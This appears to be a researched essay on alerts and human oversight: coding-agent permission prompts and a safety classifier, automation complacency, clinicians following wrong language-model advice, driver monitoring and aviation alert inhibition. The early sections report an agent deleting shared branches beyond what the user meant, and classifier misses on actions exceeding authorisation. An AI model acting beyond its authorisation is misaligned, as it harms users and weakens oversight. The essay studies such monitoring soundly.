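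Surveys of developers suggest that careful people also approve agents' actions without close review. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action this way. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems were also more likely to do so, for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

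Salerno and colleagues found that 34% of practitioners had become less careful about permission requests over time, but 77% paid closer attention to requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. Volunteers reported these habits themselves, but the findings suggest that some developers save their attention for requests that look risky. Salerno and colleagues note that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a preference, so an agent's maker shouldn't assume that someone who has approved the same request many times wants to approve it permanently.

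Browser security warnings raised similar problems before coding agents existed. Salerno and colleagues summarise research in which people responded differently depending on how warnings were presented, and paid less attention to them after repeated exposure. Permission requests may be harder to handle well. A browser warning usually concerns a website the person chose to visit, whereas the agent chooses the command, so the developer has to work out both what the command does and whether the task needs it.

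### A classifier in place of the person

Anthropic's replacement for most permission requests is called auto mode. It became the default for new sessions on several plans on August 14, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, later versions of Claude Code start sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor in auto mode whatever plan the user has. The system works in five steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. As Anthropic explains, a rule can block an action or require a request, and both kinds take effect before the classifier. Auto mode sets aside standing permissions that are broad enough to run any code.
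2. Some low-risk actions, such as reading files, go ahead without review.
3. For riskier actions, such as most shell commands, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks when in doubt.
4. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier considers it again with more reasoning and makes the final decision.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

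The classifier has to assess both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development in the code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague and the deletion would be irreversible.

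Adding the second check greatly reduces false blocks but lets more real dangers through. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full system blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

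*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on tasks designed to leave the permitted scope or risk unclear. Auto mode missed most of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. The paper attributes the difference from Anthropic's results to the unusual tasks, so the miss rate isn't an estimate for everyday work. The results do show that the classifier is least dependable when instructions are ambiguous, which is also when asking the user would be most useful.

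Another approach is to judge a command by its effects rather than its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the effects to a separate model. Caper keeps the result if the model approves and otherwise restores the earlier state. In its developers' own tests, it let through less harm than six existing systems. It can't undo effects outside the isolated copy, so it disables outside network access, which limits the work it can handle.

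Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, regardless of the classifier's judgement about consent. To send them, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add other categories of action, which auto mode will then refuse even if one of their users asks for them.

Returning to manual approval guards against an agent that keeps trying something risky. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, also describes this fallback in Claude Code. False blocks alone should rarely trigger it. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate 20 false blocks. But they may cluster if the classifier misinterprets something about a project. When nobody is present to approve actions, as in an automated job, Claude Code ends the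 process instead.

The main gain for users is fewer interruptions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If the classifier reviews actions at least as well as the user does, most of the time saved is a clear benefit.

### Production changes

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers use, even though people in one study approved 86% of dangerous commands. It compares auto mode with the way people typically handle a stream of requests. For someone who examines every action carefully, Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression".

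Reviewing a few production changes carefully should be easier than staying alert through hundreds of routine commands. A developer can write a rule that requires the agent to ask permission before running any production command, and the rule will still apply in auto mode. Many developers would probably welcome this, since 65% of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

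The content of the request also matters. In the same survey, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve changes to production settings without close review. These developers may have been more careful in general, but a request that shows exactly what will change at least gives the developer something to check.

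## Automation complacency

Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. Auto mode removes most permission requests, so the developer has to decide how closely to watch the agent, and the easiest choice is to stop watching. Complacency is too much reliance on a system when it raises no alert, whereas alarm fatigue is too little compliance, meaning that people respond too little to the alerts it does raise.

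### One patient, three errors

Suppose a hospital patient develops sepsis overnight, and his nurse has software that predicts it. The nurse could fail him in three ways.

- **Alarm fatigue:** The software raises a correct alert, but the nurse closes it unread because most of the earlier ones were false.
- **Complacency:** The software misses the sepsis and raises no alert. The nurse used to look in on every patient with a fever, but now skips this one because the software usually catches such cases.
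- **Automation bias:** The nurse finds the man confused and breathing fast, but the software attributes his condition to dehydration. The nurse accepts this wrong advice despite the evidence at the bedside.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. They study the automation's first failure after a long run of correct performance. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) distinguish the two less sharply in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a widely used synthesis. They count omissions as well as wrong actions as results of automation bias, and treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects that both depend on where people direct their attention.

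### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiments on complacency. Forty people worked on a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves.

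The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were substantially worse than the others at detecting the routine's failures. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whatever the routine's reliability, so the effect seems to require other work that competes for attention.

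*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report, describes a 24-person experiment of the same type in more detail. The screen showed four meters, and 16 malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block. The automated routine caught 14 of them at high reliability and nine at low reliability. When it caught one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre.

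The two groups did not differ significantly at first. After the fourth block, the group whose routine varied in reliability caught more than 80% of the failures, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. The routine then shut down for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer failures than the other group.

Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the routine caught 14 malfunctions or nine. This is surprising because a routine that misses seven faults in ten minutes gives people plenty of reason to check. The researchers attribute the result to people forming an early impression of a consistent system and then no longer revising it. With only 24 participants, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of reliability level.

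Real systems are usually much more reliable than either level. A pilot may fly for months without a failure, so these experiments provide little evidence of how often people would catch a very rare one. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, both experts and beginners become complacent, and simple practice does not overcome complacency.

### Whether less checking is a mistake

One objection is that people should check a reliable system less, because checking takes time from other work and a person who checked everything would gain little from the automation. The threshold rule for alerts also applies to checks. Here *p* is the probability that a hazard is present when the system is silent, *B* is the loss that a check would avert, and *C* is the loss from a needless check.

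In the earlier illustration, a model with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity screened 10,000 patients, of whom 2% had the condition. It raised no alert for 9,350 patients, 40 of whom (0.43%) had the condition. If *B* is 1,000 and the burden of a glance at the chart is 2, a glance is worthwhile when the patient's chance of having the condition is above about 0.2%, so the nurse should glance at every chart. With 95% sensitivity, only about 0.11% of the patients without an alert would have the condition, and the nurse should look only at those who seem ill for some other reason. Skipping the other charts would then be the right policy, though an observer might call it complacency.

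A careful trade-off between checking and other work doesn't easily explain the experiments' results. The routine was equally reliable for the constant and variable groups when averaged over the session, yet the variable group caught far more of the routine's failures. In the 1992 report, the groups did not differ significantly in how well they steered, so the constant group could apparently have checked more without doing worse at the other work.

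However, the participants had been told to focus on steering and fuel, and nothing real was at stake. Both groups had the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the difference between the groups, but they may have lowered detection in both. A low detection rate alone therefore doesn't show that a person is complacent. That also depends on how much checking would have been worthwhile, given the stakes and how often the system fails.

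People seldom know how often an AI system fails. A nurse sees false alerts at once but may never learn about a patient the software missed, particularly if the patient moved to another ward. The nurse is then likely to underestimate the failure rate, *p*, and even someone who responds rationally to that estimate would check too little.

### Systems prone to false alerts and systems prone to misses

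Two systems that make the same number of errors can affect people very differently, depending on whether the errors are false alerts or misses. Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance implies that compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, because people act on alerts that tend to be right. Reliance should depend on how often there is no problem when the system gives no alert. False alerts should therefore make people slower to respond to alerts, while misses should make them watch the raw data more closely and neglect their other work.

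Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, used eye movements to measure how much people flying a simulated drone depended on alerts that were only 60% reliable. Eye movements are a good measure of this because a person who doesn't trust the system to catch every failure has to look at the gauges.

Later work suggests that compliance and reliance are not fully separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley reported in 2007 that a system prone to misses mainly reduced reliance, as expected, but one prone to false alerts reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more. One plausible reason is that false alerts are conspicuous, so a person who has seen many of them may also stop trusting the system when it gives no alert.

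A common rule of thumb, from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, is that a diagnostic aid with a reliability below about 70% is worse than none. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at about 75% and adds that people may keep depending on an aid below it, even when they would do better to ignore it. The harm comes from this continued dependence or from the effort of dealing with the aid, since an aid that people ignored without effort would leave them no worse off.

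The threshold has held up only moderately well. In Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, people looked for military targets in a drone simulator, and an automated detector that was only 60% reliable still helped them. The break-even point probably depends on how hard the task is without help. A poor detector may help someone who would find half the targets alone a good deal, but it can add little for someone who would find 90%.

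The rule also works poorly for rare hazards, because "reliability" in these experiments usually means the share of all judgements that are correct. By that measure, the first Epic sepsis model was right in about 80% of hospital stays at Michigan, which is above the threshold, despite its many misses and false alerts. A model that never raised an alert would have been right in 93% of stays. For rare hazards, designers need to assess misses and false alerts separately.

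### Why fewer false alerts can make misses costlier

If false alerts reduce people's reliance on a system, removing them should increase it. This is usually welcome because it frees time for other work. But people who check less also catch fewer of the hazards that the system misses.

Suppose 100 patients on a group of wards develop a dangerous condition. The old software detects 80 of them but raises so many false alerts that nurses keep checking patients themselves and find 12 of the 20 it misses. Eight patients go unnoticed. The new software detects 90 and raises few false alerts. If the nurses now trust it and find only one of the ten it misses, nine patients go unnoticed, one more than before, even though the new software misses fewer patients and raises fewer false alerts.

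For the new software to do better in this example, nurses have to find more than two of the ten missed patients. The comparison also assumes that nurses act on every correct alert. If false alerts had led them to ignore even a few of the old system's 80 correct ones, the new software would be clearly better. Whether higher accuracy makes outcomes worse is therefore an empirical question that a hospital can't answer from the model's sensitivity and specificity alone.

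Complacency is more dangerous when a designer reduces false alerts by raising the threshold, because the system misses more problems just as people stop looking for them. A better model can reduce both false alerts and misses, so some loss of checking is less likely to cause harm.

One countermeasure is to make people check a sample of cases in which the system raised no alert. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this for software that screens cyber alerts on a submarine. The software would handle more alerts by itself when the crew is busy, so the operator could get into the habit of approving whatever it does. The proposal therefore includes periodic compulsory reviews and a record of every alert the software withheld from the operator.

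Conklin and colleagues have not tested the design. They hope that the reviews will have an effect like that of variable reliability in the flight simulation. But people in the simulation saw many failures because the routine's reliability did vary. Reviews of a very accurate system would nearly all confirm that it was right, and could become another task that people do without thinking. Adding a few known errors to the sample would keep people looking, and would also measure how many they catch, as the dangerous command did in Anthropic's study of testers.

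### Doctors and wrong advice from language models

Language models have made automation bias easier to study, because researchers can insert an error into a convincing answer. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or ones with deliberate, clinically significant errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

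All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so training did not make them immune to automation bias. This agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions don't prevent it. The trial can't show whether the course reduced the bias, because it had no untrained physicians for comparison.

Counting how often people agree with wrong advice can overstate automation bias, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. A simulation in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows how much this matters. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only about half of them, chosen at random.

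When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see it and 38.8% of those where the doctor could not. Doctors and the software evidently made similar mistakes on difficult cases. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.89 to 5.19. The assistant seemed to help overall, because the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. At least one researcher is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, and the cases were deliberately hard.

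The form of the advice also affects how often people follow it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave every group the same 20 cases to diagnose. One group had no help. The other three saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of five, or with step-by-step reasoning.

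Seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped most, raising accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning followed it about 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. Those who saw a ranked list of diagnoses followed a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. This is surprising because a list of alternatives should remind people that the first choice may be wrong. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so some of the gap may be due to differences in the cases it got wrong.

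Citations are another way to help people check an answer, but they can also lead people to trust a wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

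The physicians also judged whether each source supported the model's answer. The table shows what they did when they had disagreed with the model and either they or the model was right.

| | No source seemed to support the model | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right:** physician switched to its answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| **Model wrong:** physician gave up a right answer | 2 of 25 (8%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

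It is reasonable to trust an answer more when a source supports it, and the model was right more often in those cases. But the same habit misled physicians when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. The study did not randomly assign supportive sources, questions with persuasive evidence for a wrong answer may be harder in general, and the bottom row covers only 48 decisions. The result is still a reason to doubt that citations alone will protect people from automation bias.

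Other studies found very different rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate was higher among those where it was wrong. The experts changed their judgement only 67 times in all, so more than half of the changes were from right to wrong. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

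The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to establish the AI's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their share of correct readings still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

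Automation bias may also depend on the kind of user. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported less trust in them on average. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified images and mostly relied on their own judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A single rate of automation bias for "doctors using AI" would therefore mean very little.

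Warning users about AI advice can reduce the harm from errors in it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score and traffic light were based on the average rating from three language models made by different developers. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

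The traffic light is an alert that AI systems raise about another AI system, so it can fail in the same ways as any other alert. Other models may easily spot inserted errors because they would not have made them. But language models may share many of their natural errors, in which case the light would be green for a wrong diagnosis and could make the physician more confident in it.

Nearly all of these experiments test how clinicians respond to wrong advice on the screen. They provide much less evidence about complacency in the narrower sense, when an AI system gives no alert and a doctor has to decide whether to look. Researchers could study this by giving clinicians a reliable alerting system for several weeks, withholding a few alerts in simulated cases, and counting how many of those patients the clinicians find.

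### Alerts for inattentive drivers

Alerts designed to counter complacency are most developed in cars. They warn drivers about their own state, such as having their eyes off the road, and the car can act by itself if the driver doesn't respond. International rules set out how the alerts should escalate, and the right sequence depends on what the driver is supposed to be doing.

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane and speed on motorways while the driver does something else. The driver doesn't have to watch the road but must be able to take over. The main steps are:

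1. The car looks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate movement or use of the controls. It needs at least two kinds of sign within the last 30 seconds.
2. If it does not find them, it warns the driver at once. If the warning goes unanswered for 15 seconds, the car asks the driver to take over.
3. The takeover request, which the car also issues when it nears its own limits, must become more intense within four seconds.
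4. If the driver has not responded after at least ten seconds, the car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop. It can start sooner after a severe failure.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the usual limit for this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and about 160 metres. The sequence therefore works only if the car can keep driving safely for some time after issuing a request for help. If the car fails to recognise a sudden hazard, it will not issue a request.

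UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and brake while the driver remains responsible and must keep watching. Complacency is a harder problem with these systems because the driver has little to do but is supposed to catch the car's mistakes. If the driver looks away for about five seconds, the car shows a request to look back at the road, and about three seconds later it adds a stronger signal. If the driver remains inattentive, the car issues an alert to take direct control and finally stops automatically. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 180 metres before the first request.

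Both sequences escalate so that the first alert can be mild. A short glance away is common and usually harmless, so a loud alarm each time would mostly be a nuisance. A driver who doesn't respond to several signals is much more likely to be asleep or ill, which justifies a more drastic and disruptive response. With the automatic stop, safety no longer depends entirely on the driver responding, though a stationary car in a motorway lane is itself a hazard.

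It is clearer that drivers respond to the alerts than that the alerts restore their attention. In research that the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for several weeks. Alerts that escalated beyond the first reminder became much less common after the first week, but the drivers also looked away and took their hands off the wheel more around the time of the reminders. They seem to have learned what would keep the alerts from escalating. A company that counted only escalated alerts would have concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

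Drivers can satisfy a steering-wheel sensor more easily than a camera that tracks their eyes, but the camera can't detect whether a driver who looks at the road is thinking about it. Watching for rare failures is also tiring. In a 40-minute simulated drive, people supervising a partly automated car detected fewer hazards as time went on, and did worse when the monitoring was more demanding. An alert can bring drivers' eyes back to the road without stopping this decline.

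Tesla has been at the centre of the dispute over relaxing such alerts. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that a new version of its supervised driving software would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Nearly every US state bans texting while driving, and the driver is still legally responsible for the car. The argument for looser monitoring is that strict alerts lead some drivers to switch the automation off, text, and switch it back on, which is probably more dangerous than texting with it on. Relaxing alerts in light traffic would also reduce nuisance alerts.

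The argument against looser alerts is that a driver can't supervise a car while reading a message, and there may be a stationary vehicle or a pedestrian ahead even in light traffic. Looser monitoring also implies that the system is good enough to leave alone, so drivers could check the road less even when they aren't texting. Which setting is safer depends on how many people would switch the system off under strict alerts and how much more everyone else would look away under looser ones. A manufacturer could measure both by randomly giving cars stricter or looser alerts and comparing crashes and emergency interventions over all driving, including the miles with the automation off. Loosening the alerts for a test would be hard to justify on public roads, but a trial could start from the looser setting and tighten it for half the cars.

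## Holding alerts back during critical phases

Aircraft designers hold alerts back when the pilots' task is hardest, whereas the dispute over Tesla's software is about relaxing alerts when traffic is light and driving is easy. In the seconds around takeoff and landing, pilots have little attention to spare and little time to undo a mistake, so a correct alert that would help them in cruise can do harm. Designers have to decide whether to give the crew that alert immediately or a minute later.

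### Grounds for holding an alert back

FAA guidance gives three reasons to inhibit an alert:

- The alert could create a hazard if it distracted the crew or they responded to it.
- It gives the crew information they don't need.
- It is one of several consequences of a single fault, and the system can combine them into one higher-level alert.

The crew loses nothing when a system holds back useless information, and they still learn about a fault when it combines several alerts into one. The choice is hard only when an alert is useful but could distract the crew or prompt a harmful response. The length of the delay then matters, because the alert could return while the crew is still busy, or come so late that the fault has become worse.

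A 1981 FAA study by Boeing, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas recommended delaying non-critical alerts while the crew's workload is high. Some airliners already did this. The L-1011 and the DC-10 held back alerts from certain systems during landing, and Concorde and the Airbus A300 held back all but a few critical warnings during takeoff.

The study cites a simulator experiment by Po-Chedley and Burington in which pilots responded faster and made fewer errors when the system inhibited some alerts. That result supports inhibiting alerts in general, but it doesn't show which alerts can safely wait. The 21 pilots questioned for the study agreed on very little about which alerts a system should inhibit and when. Many wanted to hold back everything except the most serious messages during the last part of the takeoff and during the final approach.

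They agreed much more on how to do it, with 90% preferring to hold back only one part of the alert. If an engine caught fire on final approach, for example, many would have silenced the bell but kept the warning light. This form of demotion was a preference among 21 pilots, not one of the study's recommendations, but some airliners work in much the same way.

### An airliner's takeoff

Takeoff is a good example because the right response to a fault changes within a few seconds. Before each flight, the crew works out a decision speed, V1. To abandon the takeoff, they have to start stopping by the time the aircraft reaches V1, because after that there may not be enough runway left.

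The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a rejected takeoff by a British Airways Boeing 777 with a V1 of 149 knots. During the takeoff run there was a bang, the aircraft veered left and a voice announced "engine fail". The captain began to stop two seconds after the bang, at about 77 knots. At 149 knots, the aircraft would have had about 3.7 times as much kinetic energy, which increases with the square of speed, and less runway left to stop on.

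Many airliners silence cautions during takeoff from about 80 knots. At low speed, a crew can stop for a minor fault with little risk and taxi back, but at 130 knots stopping is itself dangerous, and few faults justify it. The air-conditioning fault in Berman and colleagues' example can wait until the aircraft is climbing. If the caution light came on at 130 knots, the crew would have a second or two to decide whether it mattered, and some crews might stop.

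The fire bell stays active until V1, because an engine fire is a good reason to stop while there is still room. After V1 the crew has to take off even if an engine is burning, and they can't do much about the fire until the aircraft is climbing safely. A loud bell before then could startle them into a mistake. In New York in 1992, an L-1011 crew reacted to a false stall warning just after liftoff by landing back on the runway, and the aircraft was destroyed.

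Some Boeing aircraft therefore silence the fire bell briefly during takeoff. Old Smokey (2007) repeats a passage from the Boeing 757's documentation in a pilots' forum post, *B737NG engine fire just below V1*. According to the passage, the system holds back the fire bell and master warning lights from rotation, when the pilot raises the nose, until the aircraft reaches 400 feet or 20 seconds have passed, whichever comes first. A written fire message still appears on the display. If the warning condition still exists when this period ends, the bell and lights come on at once. The Boeing 717 has a similar delay, which begins at V1 and ends at 400 feet, or after 25 seconds in flight at the latest.

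The Airbus A320, by contrast, does not seem to hold back any engine fire signals just after V1. NASA's *A320 Alerting Issues* lists every signal the crew gets if an engine catches fire at that point, including a red message, flashing red lights and a chime that repeats until a pilot cancels it. The column for inhibits is empty, though this is fairly weak evidence because it may never have been filled in. The A320 does hold back less important messages. When an engine fails, for example, it holds back the separate message about the generator, leaving only a light on the overhead panel.

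An immediate chime can cause harm if the warning is false. Hot air leaking from an engine's ducts can set off the A320's fire detectors, and NASA notes that the pilots have no obvious way to tell this from a real fire. The engine may keep running in either case. A false warning could lead a crew to abandon a takeoff or shut down a healthy engine. With a muted bell, the crew would be safely in the air before they had to make that decision. But a crew trained to fly first and deal with the fire afterwards may cope just as well with a chime, and one design may not suit every cockpit.

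### A test for delaying an alert

The threshold rule described earlier determines whether an alert is worth raising. Even an alert that easily passes can come at a bad time, so timing needs a separate test.

Suppose a system could raise an alert now or after a delay of *d* seconds. Let *q* be the extra probability of a wrong reaction if the alert comes now, and *H* the harm such a reaction would do. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, and *L*(*d*) the extra loss if the response to a real hazard starts *d* seconds later. The system should hold the alert back only if

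*qH* > *pL*(*d*).

The table applies this to three alerts, using made-up numbers. In the first two rows, the wrong reaction is a needless stop at high speed, with an average harm of 5,000. In the third, it is an attempt to land again, with a harm of 1,000,000.

| Alert | Harm from alerting now, *qH* | Loss from delay, *pL* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-conditioning fault, just before V1 | 1% × 5,000 = 50 | 90% × 1 = 0.9 | Hold back |
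| Engine fire, just before V1 | 50% × 5,000 = 2,500 | 50% × 20,000 = 10,000 | Alert now |
| Engine fire, just after rotation | 0.1% × 1,000,000 = 1,000 | 50% × 400 = 200 | Hold back for 20 seconds |

In both engine-fire rows, half of the warnings are false. Before V1, a crew that hears the bell will stop, which is a mistake if the warning is false. The bell is still worth sounding, because a delay would carry a burning aircraft past the point where it could stop. A few seconds later the crew can no longer stop, so it loses much less by waiting. The pilots are very busy in both cases, so a system deciding whether to inhibit an alert has to consider what the crew can still do as well as its workload.

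The test also gives the longest acceptable delay. In the third row, each second of delay adds 20 to the loss from a real fire, or 10 to the expected loss after allowing for false warnings. The expected loss from waiting therefore reaches 1,000 after 100 seconds. A 20-second inhibit easily passes the test, but one that lasted until the aircraft reached cruising altitude would fail.

*L* is easy to overestimate or underestimate. An earlier alert gains nothing if the crew wouldn't act any sooner. On the A320, pilots with an engine fire after V1 should first control the aircraft, then fly the standard climb for an engine failure, and only then start the fire procedure, so a bell that comes 20 seconds earlier may save only a few seconds, or none.

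A designer who considers only the typical case can make the opposite mistake. Suppose that responding 20 seconds late to a certain kind of fault causes an extra loss of 1 in 99 cases out of 100, but in the other case the fault gets out of control and causes a loss of 10,000. The average loss is about 101, so an inhibit that looks harmless in nearly every test could still be a bad idea.

The probability of a wrong reaction, *q*, is even harder to measure. If the bell causes one bad mistake in 1,000 takeoffs with an engine fire, researchers would see only about three in 3,000 simulated takeoffs, and few experiments are that large. Designers can measure milder effects, such as how far the aircraft strays from its path when the bell rings, but they have to guess how often these would lead to an accident.

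### Bounded deferral

Software for office workers has a similar problem, though the stakes are usually lower. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, and his colleagues studied a method called bounded deferral. The software holds a message while the user is busy and delivers it as soon as the user is free, or after a fixed time limit if the user is still busy.

The main difference from a takeoff is that nobody knows when the user will be free. Suppose an interruption costs *C* while the user is busy and nothing once the user is free. Suppose also that busy spells last another *m* minutes on average, however long they have already lasted, and that the message loses *h* in value for each minute it waits. In the next minute, the software has roughly a 1/*m* chance of avoiding the cost *C*. It should keep waiting as long as

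*C* / *m* > *h*.

If an interruption does 10 units of harm and users are free after three minutes on average, the software should wait as long as the delay does less than about 3.3 units of harm a minute. It would still interrupt users about 19% of the time if it waited at most five minutes, and about 4% of the time if it waited at most ten.

In this simple model, the time already spent waiting doesn't matter. If *h* is constant, the software should either interrupt at once or wait as long as necessary, so a fixed limit needs another justification. One is that delay often does more harm the longer it lasts. A reminder about a meeting in ten minutes loses nearly all its value in the last few minutes. Also, someone who has been busy for an hour may be likely to stay busy for another hour, which increases *m* and makes waiting a worse choice. The software may also have rated the message's urgency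 wrongly, and a limit keeps that error from delaying the message indefinitely.

The same rule can help an AI assistant decide when to interrupt. Delaying a coding agent's permission request usually just leaves the agent idle, so it can hold the request until the developer reaches a natural break. But if the agent notices that a command it started earlier is deleting customer records, the loss grows every second and it should interrupt immediately. Better still, it should stop the command first, which reduces *h* and lets the message wait a minute or two if the developer is in the middle of something difficult.

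An assistant also has to infer whether someone is busy from typing, calendars or conversation. These are less reliable than an airliner's accurate measurements of speed and height, which are a good guide to what the pilots are doing. A developer who has stopped typing, for example, may be thinking hard. The drone assistant that Das and colleagues describe avoids part of this problem by shortening its messages, which reduces *C* without delaying them. This seems especially useful when several problems are urgent at once.

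### The Washington midair collision

On the evening of January 29, 2025, a regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died. The jet had a collision-avoidance system, but an inhibit prevented it from issuing instructions to manoeuvre.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists the limits of both aircraft's traffic alerts as a contributing factor, but attributes the collision mainly to other causes. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and had not acted on warnings about the risk. Controllers relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the helicopter's crew did not keep clear of the jet.

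The jet's Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and gives two kinds of alert. A *traffic advisory* is a spoken "Traffic, traffic" with the other aircraft marked on a display, so that the pilots can look for it. A *resolution advisory* is an instruction, such as "Climb, climb". In the FAA's terms, a traffic advisory is much like a caution and a resolution advisory is like a warning.

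The jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. They never received a resolution advisory, because TCAS II doesn't issue one below 900 feet above the ground during a descent. The airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone.

The advisory was of little use to the crew. They were turning towards a short runway at night in gusty wind, and the spoken alert didn't tell them where to look. When investigators recreated the approach in a simulator, both pilots rated the workload as intolerable, and one said he had "very little spare capacity". The NTSB thinks the real crew probably didn't make a focused search for the helicopter.

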